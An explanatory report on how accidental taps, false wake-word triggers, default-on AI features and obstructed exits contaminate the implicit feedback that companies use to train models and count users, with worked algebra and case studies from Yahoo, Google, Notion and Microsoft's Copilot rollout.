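# Accidental and Forced Interactions in Implicit User Feedback

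## What implicit feedback is and how it becomes contaminated

Implicit feedback is behaviour that software records during ordinary use and that its makers interpret as a sign of what people want. A search engine logs which results people open, a shop logs what they buy and send back, and a chatbot logs whether someone copied the answer, asked the same question again or returned the next day. Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user volunteers or gives on request, such as a star rating, a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers. Companies collect both but have far more implicit feedback, which they use to tune search engines, social feeds and language models, and to work out how many people use a product.

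Some usage records come from people who did not want what they used. For example, a user may tap the wrong button, an assistant may open by itself and create a session in the log, or a subscriber may give up looking for the cancellation page and stay another month. Data interpreted as evidence of users' preferences is contaminated when it includes such records.

### What products record

Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, studied this kind of evidence long before anyone trained a chatbot on it. Kelly and Teevan's *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* (2003) sorted thirty papers by the purpose of the user behaviour they studied. The purposes were to examine something (view, scroll, query), retain it (save, print, buy), refer to it (copy and paste, forward, link), annotate it, or create it. More than half of the papers dealt with opening and viewing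 whole documents, probably because those acts are easy to log for every document.

Signals that are easy to log are not always meaningful. In an experiment described by Kelly and Teevan, Claypool and colleagues gave 75 students a modified browser and asked them to rate each page before it closed. Time on the page and total scrolling correlated strongly with the 1,823 ratings, but the number of mouse clicks did not help predict them. Kelly and Teevan also warned that display time is not the same as reading time, and that reading a page for a long time does not necessarily indicate interest.

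Today's logs are much more detailed. X (2026), formerly Twitter, published code for its main feed in which a model predicts the probability of fifteen actions for each post, including likes, replies, clicks, expanding a photo, dwell (lingering on the post) and blocking the author. The feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights on actions such as blocks and reports. Programming tools keep similar records. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) set April 24 as the start of a policy under which the company trains models on individual customers' use of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opt out. The listed data include the suggestions a programmer accepted or modified, the code around the cursor and navigation patterns.

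People seldom click on anything in chatbots, so clicks provide little implicit feedback there. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, therefore recorded mouse movements, and gaze through webcams, while paid workers questioned language models. The mouse followed the eyes closely for medium and long answers but hardly at all for short ones, because readers didn't need to scroll. This means the mouse data partly reflected the size of the text box.

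### Why companies prefer behaviour to ratings

Users rarely rate an AI assistant's answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, which the study attributes to their having little motivation to interrupt their work. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent, found 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. The same sessions contained 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones, which the study interprets as signs that an answer had failed.

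Asking users for feedback more often may not help. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, note that direct requests can be disruptive, and Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which frequent requests lowered satisfaction. Implicit feedback takes no extra effort from users because it comes from their behaviour, which is available from every session.

Ratings are also skewed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude models, cautions that the users who rate conversations are self-selected and may be more likely to rate very good and very bad ones. Satisfied users often leave without saying so. Only 1.25% of user messages in the chat logs behind *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) contained positive feedback. Politeness also distorts what users say, and *Learning through Discernment* (2026) says an advantage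 of actions is that they "carry no courtesy". For example, a user may thank the assistant but give up without buying anything.

Implicit feedback is ambiguous. As Hong and colleagues point out, a person may share an answer because it was good or to complain about it. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, tracked the eyes of people using a search engine and concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". Clicks were hard to interpret as absolute judgements of a page, but on average they showed reasonably accurately which of two results people preferred.

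Usage of the terms varies a little. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can add to replies from Meta's chatbot, and calls them implicit feedback. Under the definitions above they are explicit, because a user who adds a heart is volunteering a judgement.

### Training systems and counting users

Developers can use these records to train the product. For language models, the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people would prefer a given output. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers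 earn higher scores from the reward model. Human preferences affect this last step only through those scores, so a mistake in the preference data can become a mistake in what the language model is optimised to do.

The preferences in the second step often come from annotators, but they can come from users' behaviour instead. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor turns users' responses into reward signals and ships a new version of Composer as often as every five hours.

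The other use is counting. Companies publish numbers of active users, each under its own rules, and product teams track retention, the share of users who return or stay subscribed after a given period. Investors and forecasters treat the totals as evidence of how fast a technology is spreading. The same record can serve both uses, so someone who opens a chat panel by mistake may be counted as an active user in a company's statistics and stored in another database as an example of a person who liked it.

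### Slips, imposed use and obstructed exits

Accidental interactions are ones the user did not intend, such as touching an advertisement while scrolling or waking a voice assistant with a word that resembles its name. They can happen without bad intent on anyone's part, but small close buttons and pages that shift while loading make them more common.

Imposed use occurs when a product supplies a feature whether or not the user asked for it. A default-on feature runs or appears unless the user turns it off, and a log may count each appearance as a use. If the user has no practical way to avoid the feature, the record is a forced interaction. Many cases don't meet that condition. When the off switch is three menus deep, users can avoid the feature in principle, but how many could have done so in practice has to be measured.

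Obstructed exits make it hard for users to leave a product after they have changed their minds. A person may have wanted the product in January and want to leave by June, but the cancel option is hidden or requires a phone call and four screens of offers. Meanwhile, the log records renewals and minutes in the app, including time spent looking for the cancel button. An interface that steers people into actions they would not otherwise choose is called a dark pattern, or deceptive pattern. Obstructed exits are a familiar example, but dark patterns can also provoke slips or impose a feature.

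### Problems that resemble contamination

Bots and click fraud also put false records into logs, but those clicks come from programs or from people with a motive to fake interest. A company that identifies such an account can discard all of its records. Accidental and forced interactions come from real customers whose other actions are good evidence, so discarding all of a customer's records does not help.

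Position bias is the tendency to click whatever is listed first. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) attributes it to attention, since people are more likely to look at the top of a list. The paper distinguishes it from trust bias, in which people wrongly take a high-ranked result to be relevant because they trust the system that ranked it. In both cases the user meant to click, but the arrangement of the page influenced the choice. Accidental and forced interactions are a different problem because they record a choice that nobody made. The distinction is less sharp mathematically, as shown below.

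Accidental and forced interactions are hardest to separate from interactions that a person wants at the time and later regrets. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020) cites a finding by Lu and colleagues that more than half of the clicks in a news recommender did not reflect real preference, and gives the example of a reader who is attracted by a headline but disappointed by the article. That figure is not an accident rate, because those readers may have meant to open the article. *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (2021) likewise counts a purchase as a "false positive" if the buyer then rates the item below 3 out of 5, which does not distinguish accidental purchases from intended ones that disappointed the buyer.

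Dwell raises the same issue. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed signs that Twitter's formula left dwell out, because optimising for it amplifies material that people cannot help staring at but would never endorse. However, dwell is on X's 2026 list. Whether a momentary want should count as a preference is a question about values, which better detection of accidental interactions cannot settle.

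### The recorded rate

A little algebra shows how much damage unwanted records do. Take everyone whom a product exposes to some feature. Let w be the wanting share, the fraction of them who want it. Let h be the hit rate, the chance that the log records a use for someone who wants the feature, and u the false-use rate, the same chance for someone who does not. The recorded rate r adds up the two groups:

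r = hw + u(1 − w) = u + (h − u)w

Plotted against w, the recorded rate r is a straight line that starts at u and rises with slope h − u. The starting value u is the use that would be logged even if nobody wanted the feature, and r depends on w only through the slope. When use is fully forced, u and h both equal 1, so r is 1 whether everybody wants the feature or nobody does. The same holds at lower levels. If half of each group ends up in the log, r is 50% whatever w is, so it can't be used to estimate w.

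Vardasbi and colleagues use a formula of this shape for search results. In their model, the chance of a click is αR + β, where R is the chance that the result is relevant, α is θ(ε⁺ − ε⁻) and β is θε⁻. Here θ is the chance that the user looks at the result, and ε⁺ and ε⁻ are the chances that a relevant and an irrelevant result then appear relevant. So h corresponds to θε⁺ and u to θε⁻. Position bias changes θ and so scales both rates, while trust bias can raise u. Their proofs exclude the case where α is zero, because clicks then give no signal to learn from.

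They also stress that averaging over many clicks removes noise but not bias. A company with a billion users can know r to several decimal places and still not know w. To calculate w as (r − u)/(h − u), it needs estimates of h and u from a source other than the count. One shortcut is to set u to zero. According to *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022), the earliest corrections for position bias did this. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does the same and leaves misclicks to later work.

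Partly forced use is more misleading than the extreme case because recorded use still changes. Suppose a feature that people must seek out has h = 60% and u = 10%. If the share of users who want it rises from 20% to 60%, recorded use doubles from 20% to 40%. If the feature is instead on by default, so that h = 95% and u = 90%, the same increase in demand raises recorded use only from 91% to 93%. A redesign that raised u to 92.5%, with the share who want the feature still at 20%, would also produce 93%. In both cases, anyone looking only at the total would see a popular feature becoming slightly more popular.

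### Why a small error rate can spoil a rare signal

Even when the false-use rate is low, false uses can make up a large share of the records if few people want what is offered. If 1,000 people see a button, 50 want it and click, and 3% of the other 950 click by mistake, the log will contain about 78 clicks, about 36% of them accidental. If 500 people want the button, the same 3% rate produces only 15 mistaken clicks out of 515, or about 3%. In general, the mistaken share of the records is u(1 − w)/r, where u is the false-use rate among people who don't want the button, w is the share of people who want it, and r is the share who click.

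| People who want it, of 1,000 | Deliberate clicks | Mistaken clicks | Recorded rate | Share of clicks that are mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 500 | 15 | 51.5% | 3% |
| 50 | 50 | 28.5 | 7.9% | 36% |
| 5 | 5 | 29.9 | 3.5% | 86% |

The slip rate is the same in every row, but the number of people who could slip changes relative to the number who had a reason to click. Accidental clicks therefore distort the data most for new and niche features, and they also distort comparisons between features. The button that 50 people want has ten times the demand of the one that 5 people want, but it gets only a little more than twice the clicks.

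Accidental interactions can also make up a large share of explicit feedback when that feedback is rare. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a Love reaction, which users add by pressing and holding the message. If users did this by accident on one message in two thousand, half of the Love reactions would be accidental.

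## Accidental clicks and triggers, and how they are detected

Accidental and deliberate actions usually leave the same record. When someone touches an ad by mistake, the phone sends the ad network the same message as for an intended tap. The message includes the user, the ad and the time, but not what the person was trying to touch. The network counts the click, bills the advertiser and passes the event to the model that predicts future clicks.

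### How a slip enters the log

Fingertip size and shifting layouts cause many accidental clicks. According to Google's *Preventing accidental clicks for a better mobile ads experience* (2016), the average fingertip covers about 50 pixels when it presses on a screen, enough to catch the edge of an ad beside a button. Google's *About Confirmed Click*, a help page for publishers, explains that when an ad loads late, the browser recalculates the layout and pushes the other elements down. A finger already moving toward a link then lands on the ad.

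In AI products, a common cause of accidental triggers is a key with two functions. The document app Notion opens its AI assistant when a user presses the space bar on an empty line, and Notion's short course *What is artificial intelligence?* teaches this as the way to start. People also begin lines with a space out of habit or to indent them. PiunikaWeb's *Notion users disappointed devs prioritized AI update over other features* (2023) reported that Notion said nobody could disable the feature, though its support staff removed it for some customers who emailed repeatedly. According to the technology site Nerdschalk, users who had used up their 20 free responses could still trigger the assistant, and then got a pop-up asking them to upgrade. A guide from HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong university's continuing-education school, still taught the shortcut in 2026. The software vendor Kipwise's guide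 *How to disable or turn off Notion AI* describes an off switch in the workspace settings, so Notion has probably dropped the restriction reported in 2023.

Other companies have copied the shortcut. A user who indents paragraphs with spaces complained in Box Pulse's *New shortcuts to AI in Box Notes* of having to clear the AI prompt every time. A customer of the project-management tool ClickUp, Meyners, in *Change to more exotic shortcuts for Brain and Commands*, suspected the company of choosing such a common key to improve its usage figures. That is only a suspicion, and none of these complaints shows how often the slip happens. (Programmers can make a similar slip when they press Tab to indent a line and accept an autocomplete suggestion instead.)

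If the company counts each opening of the prompt box as a use, it counts every stray space. Counting only submitted requests excludes most stray spaces, but not those where a fast typist types the next sentence into the box and presses Enter.

Repetition makes the problem much worse for any measure like "used the assistant this month". Suppose someone who does not want the assistant starts 100 lines a week and opens it by mistake on one line in 500. The false-use rate u, the chance of at least one accidental opening, is then 0.2% per line, about 18% per week (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰), and about 55% per four weeks.

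### Finding accidents in dwell times

In *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!* (2018), Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues at Yahoo used dwell time to detect accidental clicks, since a click alone doesn't show intent. They studied ads that Yahoo's network, Gemini, placed in mobile apps, and defined dwell time as the time between a user's click on an ad and their return to the app. Ad networks commonly treated every visit shorter than a fixed cut-off, such as five seconds, as an accident. Tolomei and colleagues wanted to derive the cut-off from the data.

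They assumed that an ad receives up to three kinds of click. In an accidental click the user bounces straight back. In a short click the user meant to open the ad but didn't like what was there, and in a long click the user stayed. If each kind has its own typical dwell time, the times recorded for one ad should follow a mixture of three distributions:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + w₃f₃(x)

Here x is the dwell time, f₁, f₂ and f₃ are its distributions for the three kinds of click, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the shares of each kind, which add up to 1. These weights are unrelated to the wanting share w. Each distribution is log-normal, so the logarithm of the dwell time follows a bell curve with its own centre μ and spread σ. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between 2 and 3 seconds is much larger than the difference between 100 and 101, which is useful for detecting accidental clicks.

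The procedure has four steps:

1. For each ad with at least 100 clicks, discard visits longer than 600 seconds and fit mixtures of one, two and three components. The fitting method is maximum likelihood, which looks for the weights, centres and spreads that make the observed times most probable. No formula gives these values directly, so an algorithm called expectation-maximisation starts from a guess and improves it in rounds.
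2. Choose between the three fits with a criterion that rewards closeness to the data and penalises extra components. This matters because a more flexible mixture always fits at least as well.
3. Keep only the ads for which three components won, and take the median of the first component, e^μ₁, as that ad's estimate.
4. Take the median of these estimates over all the ads as the threshold. Any click with a shorter dwell time counts as accidental.

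Two one-month samples, each with about 10,000 ads and 6.5 million clicks, gave thresholds of 2.1 and 2.2 seconds on the app with the most traffic. A model with three components fitted best for 82.5% of that app's ads in one sample and 65.4% in the other. A third sample, with 120,000 ads and 70 million clicks over three weeks, was large enough to set a separate threshold for each app. Their median was also 2.1 seconds, with about 2.4 for Android apps and 1.8 for iOS apps.

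The agreement between samples shows that the method is stable, but not that the clicks below the threshold were accidental. Tolomei and colleagues had no known accidental clicks and considered it impossible to collect them, so they could only assume that the first component consists of accidental clicks. They also never tried more than three components. The penalty in their formula counts components, whereas the standard penalty counts parameters, and each component adds three parameters. If their software followed the formula as printed, it favoured three components more than the standard formula would.

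The threshold is also cautious. Because it is set at the median of the first component, it leaves about half of the presumed accidental clicks in the data. Yahoo kept the share of clicks below the threshold confidential, but the researchers report that it changed after one app altered its interface, as would be expected if the layout was causing accidental clicks.

### Discounting the advertiser's bill

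Yahoo could have stopped charging for accidental clicks altogether, but that would have cost the network and the app owners a lot of money. Tolomei and colleagues proposed a discount instead. They took the app with the highest share of non-accidental clicks as a benchmark and multiplied the price of an accidental click on any other app by

(non-accidental share on that app) / (non-accidental share on the benchmark app)

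On one app this factor was 0.72 in the first month and 0.66 in the second. A more cautious estimate, which allows for small samples, gave 0.79 and 0.75, so an accidental click that would have cost a dollar cost 75 cents in the second month. The discount cut the loss of revenue by about 73% compared with not charging for accidental clicks.

The factor is meant to give an advertiser the same return on every app, but that works only if the discount applies to all clicks, and the paper applies it only to accidental ones. Suppose 90% of clicks are intentional on the benchmark app and 60% on another app, so the factor is two thirds. If every click on the second app costs 67 cents instead of a dollar, the advertiser gets 0.9 intentional clicks per dollar on both apps. If only the accidental clicks are discounted, the average click costs about 87 cents and a dollar buys only 0.69 intentional clicks.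 The scheme is better understood as a compromise over revenue than as a refund of what advertisers lose to accidental clicks.

The second use of the threshold was to remove accidental clicks from a click-prediction model's training data. In a live test on about 1.8% of ad traffic in the relevant Yahoo apps, the model trained on the cleaned data raised the click-through rate (the share of displayed ads that people click) by 3.9% and revenue by 0.2%.

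### Why deleting accidental clicks biases the prediction

In *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising*, first presented in 2021, Kaplan and Shtoff (2023) studied the same ad system after it had passed to Verizon Media. They report that the company did not adopt the 2018 filter because it predicted too few clicks in online experiments and won fewer auctions. This is hard to reconcile with the gains in the 2018 paper, and they don't explain the difference, though they do explain why a filter of this kind should fail.

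When a user opens a page, the system scores each candidate ad by its expected revenue, which is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted click-through rate. The ad has to beat offers from other systems or the site's minimum price. Advertisers pay for every click, including accidental ones. A model trained without accidental clicks predicts only the intentional ones, so it underestimates the revenue, and the system loses auctions it should win.

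If 10,000 ad displays lead to 80 intentional clicks and 20 accidental ones, the true click rate is 1%. A model trained with the accidental clicks deleted learns a rate of 0.8%. At $1 per click, a bidder using that model values 1,000 displays at $8 instead of $10 and loses to a rival offering $9.

Kaplan and Shtoff spread the credit for an accidental click over all the displays that could have produced one, rather than assigning it to the particular ad. A small auxiliary model first estimates each display's chance of an accidental click from the site, the ad's position on it, the device, the browser, and how many ads the user has seen in the past month. The main model then trains on labels between 0 and 1. Displays that led to an intentional click get the label 1, and all others, including those clicked accidentally, get the auxiliary model's estimate.

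| Event | Number | Label in ordinary training | Label after deletion | Label in the corrected method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional click | 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accidental click | 20 | 1 | removed | about 0.002 |
| No click | 9,900 | 0 | 0 | about 0.002 |
| Average label | | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The average label matters because the model is trained to minimise cross-entropy, a measure of error, which makes a fully trained model's average prediction equal the average label. The corrected labels add up to 80 + 9,920 × (20/9,920) = 100, the number of clicks that advertisers pay for, so the average is correct again. The model also no longer learns to treat an accidental tap as a sign that somebody liked the ad.

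The auxiliary model estimates u, the false-use rate from the previous section, for each kind of page and user. An ad network leaves u in the prediction because it earns money from accidental clicks, but anyone using the same clicks to measure demand would have to subtract it.

In a live test, the corrected model and the ordinary one each served 1% of the traffic. Over 11 days, the corrected model earned 1.18% more per thousand displays. Kaplan and Shtoff call this the first report of a successful large advertising system that takes accidental clicks into account. The result supports the method as a way to make money, but it's only indirect evidence about intent, because they chose the three-second threshold for the quality of its predictions rather than by checking which clicks were mistakes.

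Accidental clicks were reported as 4.17% of the total, but the system had dwell times for only 13% of clicks and treated all the others as intentional. Among the clicks with a dwell time, about 32% (4.17/13) must have had one under three seconds. Neither figure is a good estimate for all clicks, because the clicks with a recorded time came only from phones and tablets and may not be typical even of clicks on those devices. The comparison between users is more useful. The share was 6.37% for people who had seen at most ten of the network's ads in the past month and 1.58% for those who had seen more than a thousand, so people who don't know a site seem to click by accident more often.

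### What the platforms did

Google and Facebook introduced simpler rules. By 2016, Google was ignoring clicks made before anyone could have read the ad. It also ignored clicks at an ad's edge, which led to far fewer purchases and other conversions than clicks near the middle. Google said its protections stopped tens of millions of accidental clicks a day. When it extended them to ads styled to match the surrounding content, conversion rates rose by more than 10% on average.

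Google's other measure, Confirmed Click, requires the user to press a second button, such as "Visit site", before the advertiser's page opens. Google automatically adds it to ad placements that seem to attract accidental clicks and removes it once click quality has improved for some time. Google still described this as its practice in August 2026. It is unclear whether the filters for fast clicks and edge clicks still run in their 2016 form.

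Facebook's two-second rule dates from August 2017 and covered Audience Network, which places Facebook's ads in other companies' apps. Facebook's *Updates to Clicks and Impression Reporting* (2017) said that people who spent less than two seconds on the destination page had almost always clicked by accident. AdExchanger's *Facebook Is Expelling Unintentional Clicks From Its Garden* reported that such clicks were not counted, the advertiser did not pay for them and the app's owner got no credit. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook Audience Network aims to solve the fat thumbs problem* quoted Facebook calling two seconds a "starting point" that it might adjust. The network still exists, and the 2026 version of Meta's policy, *Audience Network*, says that the company analyses all clicks for "patterns of abuse". I have found no confirmation that the two-second rule survives.

 

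### Short visits that satisfied the user

A person who wants a shop's opening hours or the spelling of a name may find it at a glance and leave satisfied. All of these thresholds classify very short visits like this as mistakes, and deleting such visits would remove some of the best results from the data.

The objection is weak for advertisements. Facebook's product manager Brett Vogel told AdExchanger that sales and app downloads "very, very rarely" followed visits of under two seconds. On 40 Yahoo ads, Tolomei and colleagues found a typical dwell time of about 308 seconds for clicks that led to a purchase or another result the advertiser wanted, compared with 26 seconds for other clicks. Neither finding rules out that some readers learned something without buying anything.

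Kaplan and Shtoff have better evidence, from two advertising campaigns shown in the same position on the same site. One campaign's overall click rate was 45.5% higher than the other's, but its rate of clicks shorter than three seconds was only 6.1% higher. The rate of short clicks hardly depended on the ad, as expected if people were clicking by accident. If short visits came from people who had quickly found what they wanted, the more attractive ad should have had many more of them. This is a single pair of campaigns, but the same comparison would work for other products.

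The objection is much stronger for search results and AI assistants, where people often want a single fact. Tolomei and colleagues cite work on search by Kim and colleagues, who estimated separate dwell-time distributions for satisfied and dissatisfied clicks in different segments of clicks. A two-second rule from advertising doesn't carry over to a chatbot's one-line answer. The rule is safer for a panel that someone opens and closes without typing anything, because there was no answer to satisfy them.

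Dwell time can also mislead. A visit may be long because someone opened an ad by mistake and then put the phone down, or short because someone who wanted the page gave up on a slow connection.

### False wake words

Smart speakers listen for a wake word such as "Alexa" and send audio to the company's servers when they detect it. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, reverse-engineered the software of an Amazon Echo. The device gives each candidate sound a score between 0 and 1 and wakes if the score exceeds 0.57, a threshold that drops to 0.43 while it is playing music or in a call. A larger system on Amazon's servers then checks the recording and can end the session, usually within a second or two.

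The team placed 11 speakers from eight manufacturers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber and attached light sensors to their indicator lamps. They played 13 days of television, news and speech recordings twice, replayed each suspected trigger ten times, and excluded cases where someone had said the wake word or a related one. "Alexa" produced 99 accidental triggers, roughly one for every three hours of audio. Microsoft's Cortana produced 197, Google's assistant 16 and Apple's Siri 8. Typical errors were mistaking "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri".

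The number of false triggers is a poor guide to the number of false sessions. Only 8 of Cortana's 197 false triggers got past the check on Microsoft's servers, compared with about half of false triggers across all wake words. If about half of the false triggers for "Alexa" also got through, "Alexa" would have produced about six times as many full false sessions as Cortana, despite having half as many false triggers.

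Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. The researchers filmed the speakers' lights and compared the footage with network traffic and, for Amazon and Google, with the companies' own logs. Their headline figure of 0.95 false activations per hour is for the worst combination of device, wake word and show. The device with the most distinct false activations, a Cortana speaker, had 54 in the American tests, or about 0.4 per hour of dialogue. The often-repeated figure of up to 19 a day comes from preliminary results that they have since replaced.

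For the two manufacturers whose logs the team could inspect, the logs matched the camera recordings on at least 96% of false activations, so the companies' records do include these accidental triggers.

The two studies disagree about how often Apple's HomePod activates by mistake. Dubois and colleagues counted 51 false activations in 134 hours, about 15 times the hourly rate that Schönherr and colleagues found. Schönherr and colleagues counted only triggers that recurred when they replayed the audio, which may explain part of the gap, because Dubois and colleagues found that most false activations recurred in fewer than a quarter of runs. Both rates also come from rooms with nonstop television dialogue, so neither shows how often a speaker activates by mistake in an ordinary home.

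*Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) tests a Samsung system for detecting unintended activations of a voice assistant. The test used 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, of which human annotators had judged 1,309 (36%) to be unintentional. That percentage describes the test collection, not the rate of false wake-ups in use. The system learns from what the user does next. It treats an activation as a mistake if the user cancels, says "stop" or stays silent, and it treats a command it had ignored as genuine if the user repeats it. On recordings with noise and similar problems, at one of the settings tested, this raised the share of unintended activations that the system caught from 25% to 41%, so most still got through. It also reduced the share of genuine requests wrongly blocked from 10.9% to 6.5%.

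A person who says nothing after a spoken answer may have heard all they needed, or may never have asked a question. Their silence is as ambiguous as a two-second visit to a web page. Saraswat and colleagues therefore treat users' reactions of this kind as noisy evidence, and they scored the system using annotators' judgements instead.

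## Features switched on by default or placed in the user's way

Most companies would like to prevent stray taps and false wake words, but a product that works as designed can also record use by people who never chose to use it. For example, a routine update may install a new app, a familiar button may get a new function, or AI-written text may appear above search results. Filtering out very short visits doesn't help much in these cases, because the user may not have made a mistake.

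### How a design produces use

Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025), in *Imposing AI*, documented such designs in software that people already used for other purposes. Over four months from September 2024, they collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI features from 53 interfaces, including products from Google, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Adobe. They left out products that had relied on generative AI from the start. They grouped the examples by strategy, gave each one tags such as "takes up space" and "unremovable", then compared the strategies with an existing classification of dark patterns.

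How much a log overstates demand depends largely on what users have to do before it records a use. Some features in the collection ran without any user action. The search engine Qwant placed a large box of AI-generated text above its web results, so people had to scroll further to reach the links. If a company counts each such box as a use, everyone who searches counts as a user. Then h, the chance of a recorded use for someone who wants the feature, and u, the chance for someone who doesn't, both equal 1. Strava, an exercise-tracking app, added AI comments to workouts and gave users no way to turn them off, so every comment was a forced interaction. YouTube's automatic dubbing was nearly as forced, since viewers could turn it off for a single video but the researchers knew of no setting that disabled it entirely.

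Other designs attach AI to controls people already use. WhatsApp's search bar, which used to find contacts and conversations, now also leads to Meta's AI assistant. In the note-taking app Google Keep, an AI list generator took over the floating button that designers normally reserve for a screen's main action. On Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, holding down the power button, which switches off many phones, starts Google's Gemini assistant. Recorded use then depends on habit as well as interest, and the more people relied on the old function, the more unintended uses of the AI can be recorded.

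The mildest designs only make a feature hard to overlook. Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in two toolbars, the menu bar, a tooltip and a prompt, and again whenever someone selected text. Snapchat kept its assistant at the top of the chat list even for people who never wrote to it, while inactive chats with friends moved down. Beignon and colleagues suggest that this prominence may lead people with no interest in AI to click out of curiosity or by mistake. The usual AI icon, a spark, probably adds to this. Unlike a printer or magnifying glass icon, it doesn't show what the button does, so some people will press it to find out.

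Refusals were often temporary because many prompts offered "maybe later" or something similar instead of a plain no. Notion added an AI summary column to every new database, which users could "ignore" but, unlike other columns, not delete. Suppose someone who doesn't want a feature accepts it 5% of the time, by mistake or to get rid of the prompt. If the prompt returns every month, the chance of at least one acceptance within a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). If the prompt has no "never" button, the log can't contain a firm refusal to weigh against that acceptance.

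The collection shows that these designs exist, but not how common they are. Beignon and colleagues gathered examples from their own software, from friends and colleagues, and through open calls on the social network Mastodon. They gave no counts or percentages because most of the products were American and happened to be ones they used. They didn't study how users reacted, and some of the interfaces had changed before they submitted the paper. Their main concern was the environmental impact of AI, which is one reason they judge these defaults to be against users' interests. They accept that people generally know when they are using these features, so the designs are not deceptive in the usual sense, and that some may be honest attempts to introduce AI to new users.

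### Microsoft's automatic installation of Copilot

The Microsoft 365 Copilot app gathers the AI features of Microsoft's office software in one place. On September 12, 2025, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that, by default, it would automatically install the app on Windows computers that had its desktop office programs. The app would appear in the Start menu. Microsoft first planned to begin the installations in early October but later postponed them to early December.

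On March 16, 2026, Microsoft suspended the automatic installation but left the app on computers that already had it. In a list of answers for administrators, Microsoft blamed "a technical issue" but did not describe it. On June 2, the company announced that automatic installation would resume that month, and by June 15 it had scheduled the rollout for mid-June to mid-July. It advised administrators to inform users beforehand "to avoid surprises and improve adoption". It is unclear whether the rollout finished on schedule. In August, Microsoft announced that it would rename the app "Microsoft Copilot", offer one version for work and personal accounts, and make it more widely available on desktops from mid-September.

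The installation reported in Neowin's *Microsoft resumes forced Copilot app installation on some Windows PCs* (2026) is better described as default-on than forced under the definition used here. Administrators could opt out, Microsoft exempted customers in the European Economic Area, and it installed the app only once, so the app did not return after someone removed it. However, only administrators could opt out beforehand, and the installation covered every account on the computer, so most employees had no say until the app was already there.

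Installation counts overstate use far more than counts of people who open the app, because people may never open an installed app. But they may still open an unwanted app out of curiosity, by accident, or because it replaced one they already used. Microsoft explained that people who had the app under its older Office name would receive the Copilot version as an update. An employee who had always opened that app to find a recent document would now open Copilot to do the same thing. Whether this adds to Copilot's user numbers depends on Microsoft's counting rules, which this report covers later.

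Microsoft first offered the app's new chat-centred layout as an option that was off by default, so anyone who used it had chosen to turn it on. In July it planned to give the layout to all users and remove the toggle. After that, use of the layout would show only that someone had used the app.

Microsoft has also removed some ways to open Copilot. According to Tamindir's *Microsoft Copilot'u Windows 11'de Bir Yerden Daha Kaldırıyor* (2026), Microsoft planned to remove eight Copilot options from the right-click menu for files in OneDrive, its storage service, from mid-November 2026, but keep "Ask Copilot". Windows Central's *Copilot is coming to Windows 11's new Search UI later this year* reported a promise that Copilot would be optional in the new Windows search. A fall in recorded use after such changes is no better evidence of falling demand than a rise after an automatic installation is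 of growing demand.

Because of the pause and the European exemption, otherwise similar customers received the app at different times or not at all. Microsoft could usefully compare how often these customers use Copilot, much like the methods for inferring preferences from two defaults. The comparison would need some care, because the exemption depends on where the customer organisation is based rather than where the computer is. For example, a French company's employee in the United States is exempt.

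### How many people a dark pattern moves

Experiments can measure the effect of a design directly by showing different versions to comparable groups. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered a data protection and identity theft plan to a large representative sample of American adults, who learned only afterwards that the offer was part of an experiment. In the plain version, people could accept or decline. The mild version recommended accepting and replaced the decline button with "other options", so refusing took extra steps. The aggressive version also made people who kept refusing sit through screens about identity theft before they could move on.

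The first two columns of figures below come from a presentation that Strahilevitz (2022) gave to California's privacy regulator. The last two are calculated from the second.

| Version | Accepted | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals | Acceptance among people who would refuse the plain offer | Share of acceptances due to the design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 11% | 11% | – | – |
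| Mild | 26% | 25% | 16% | 56% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% | 29% | 70% |

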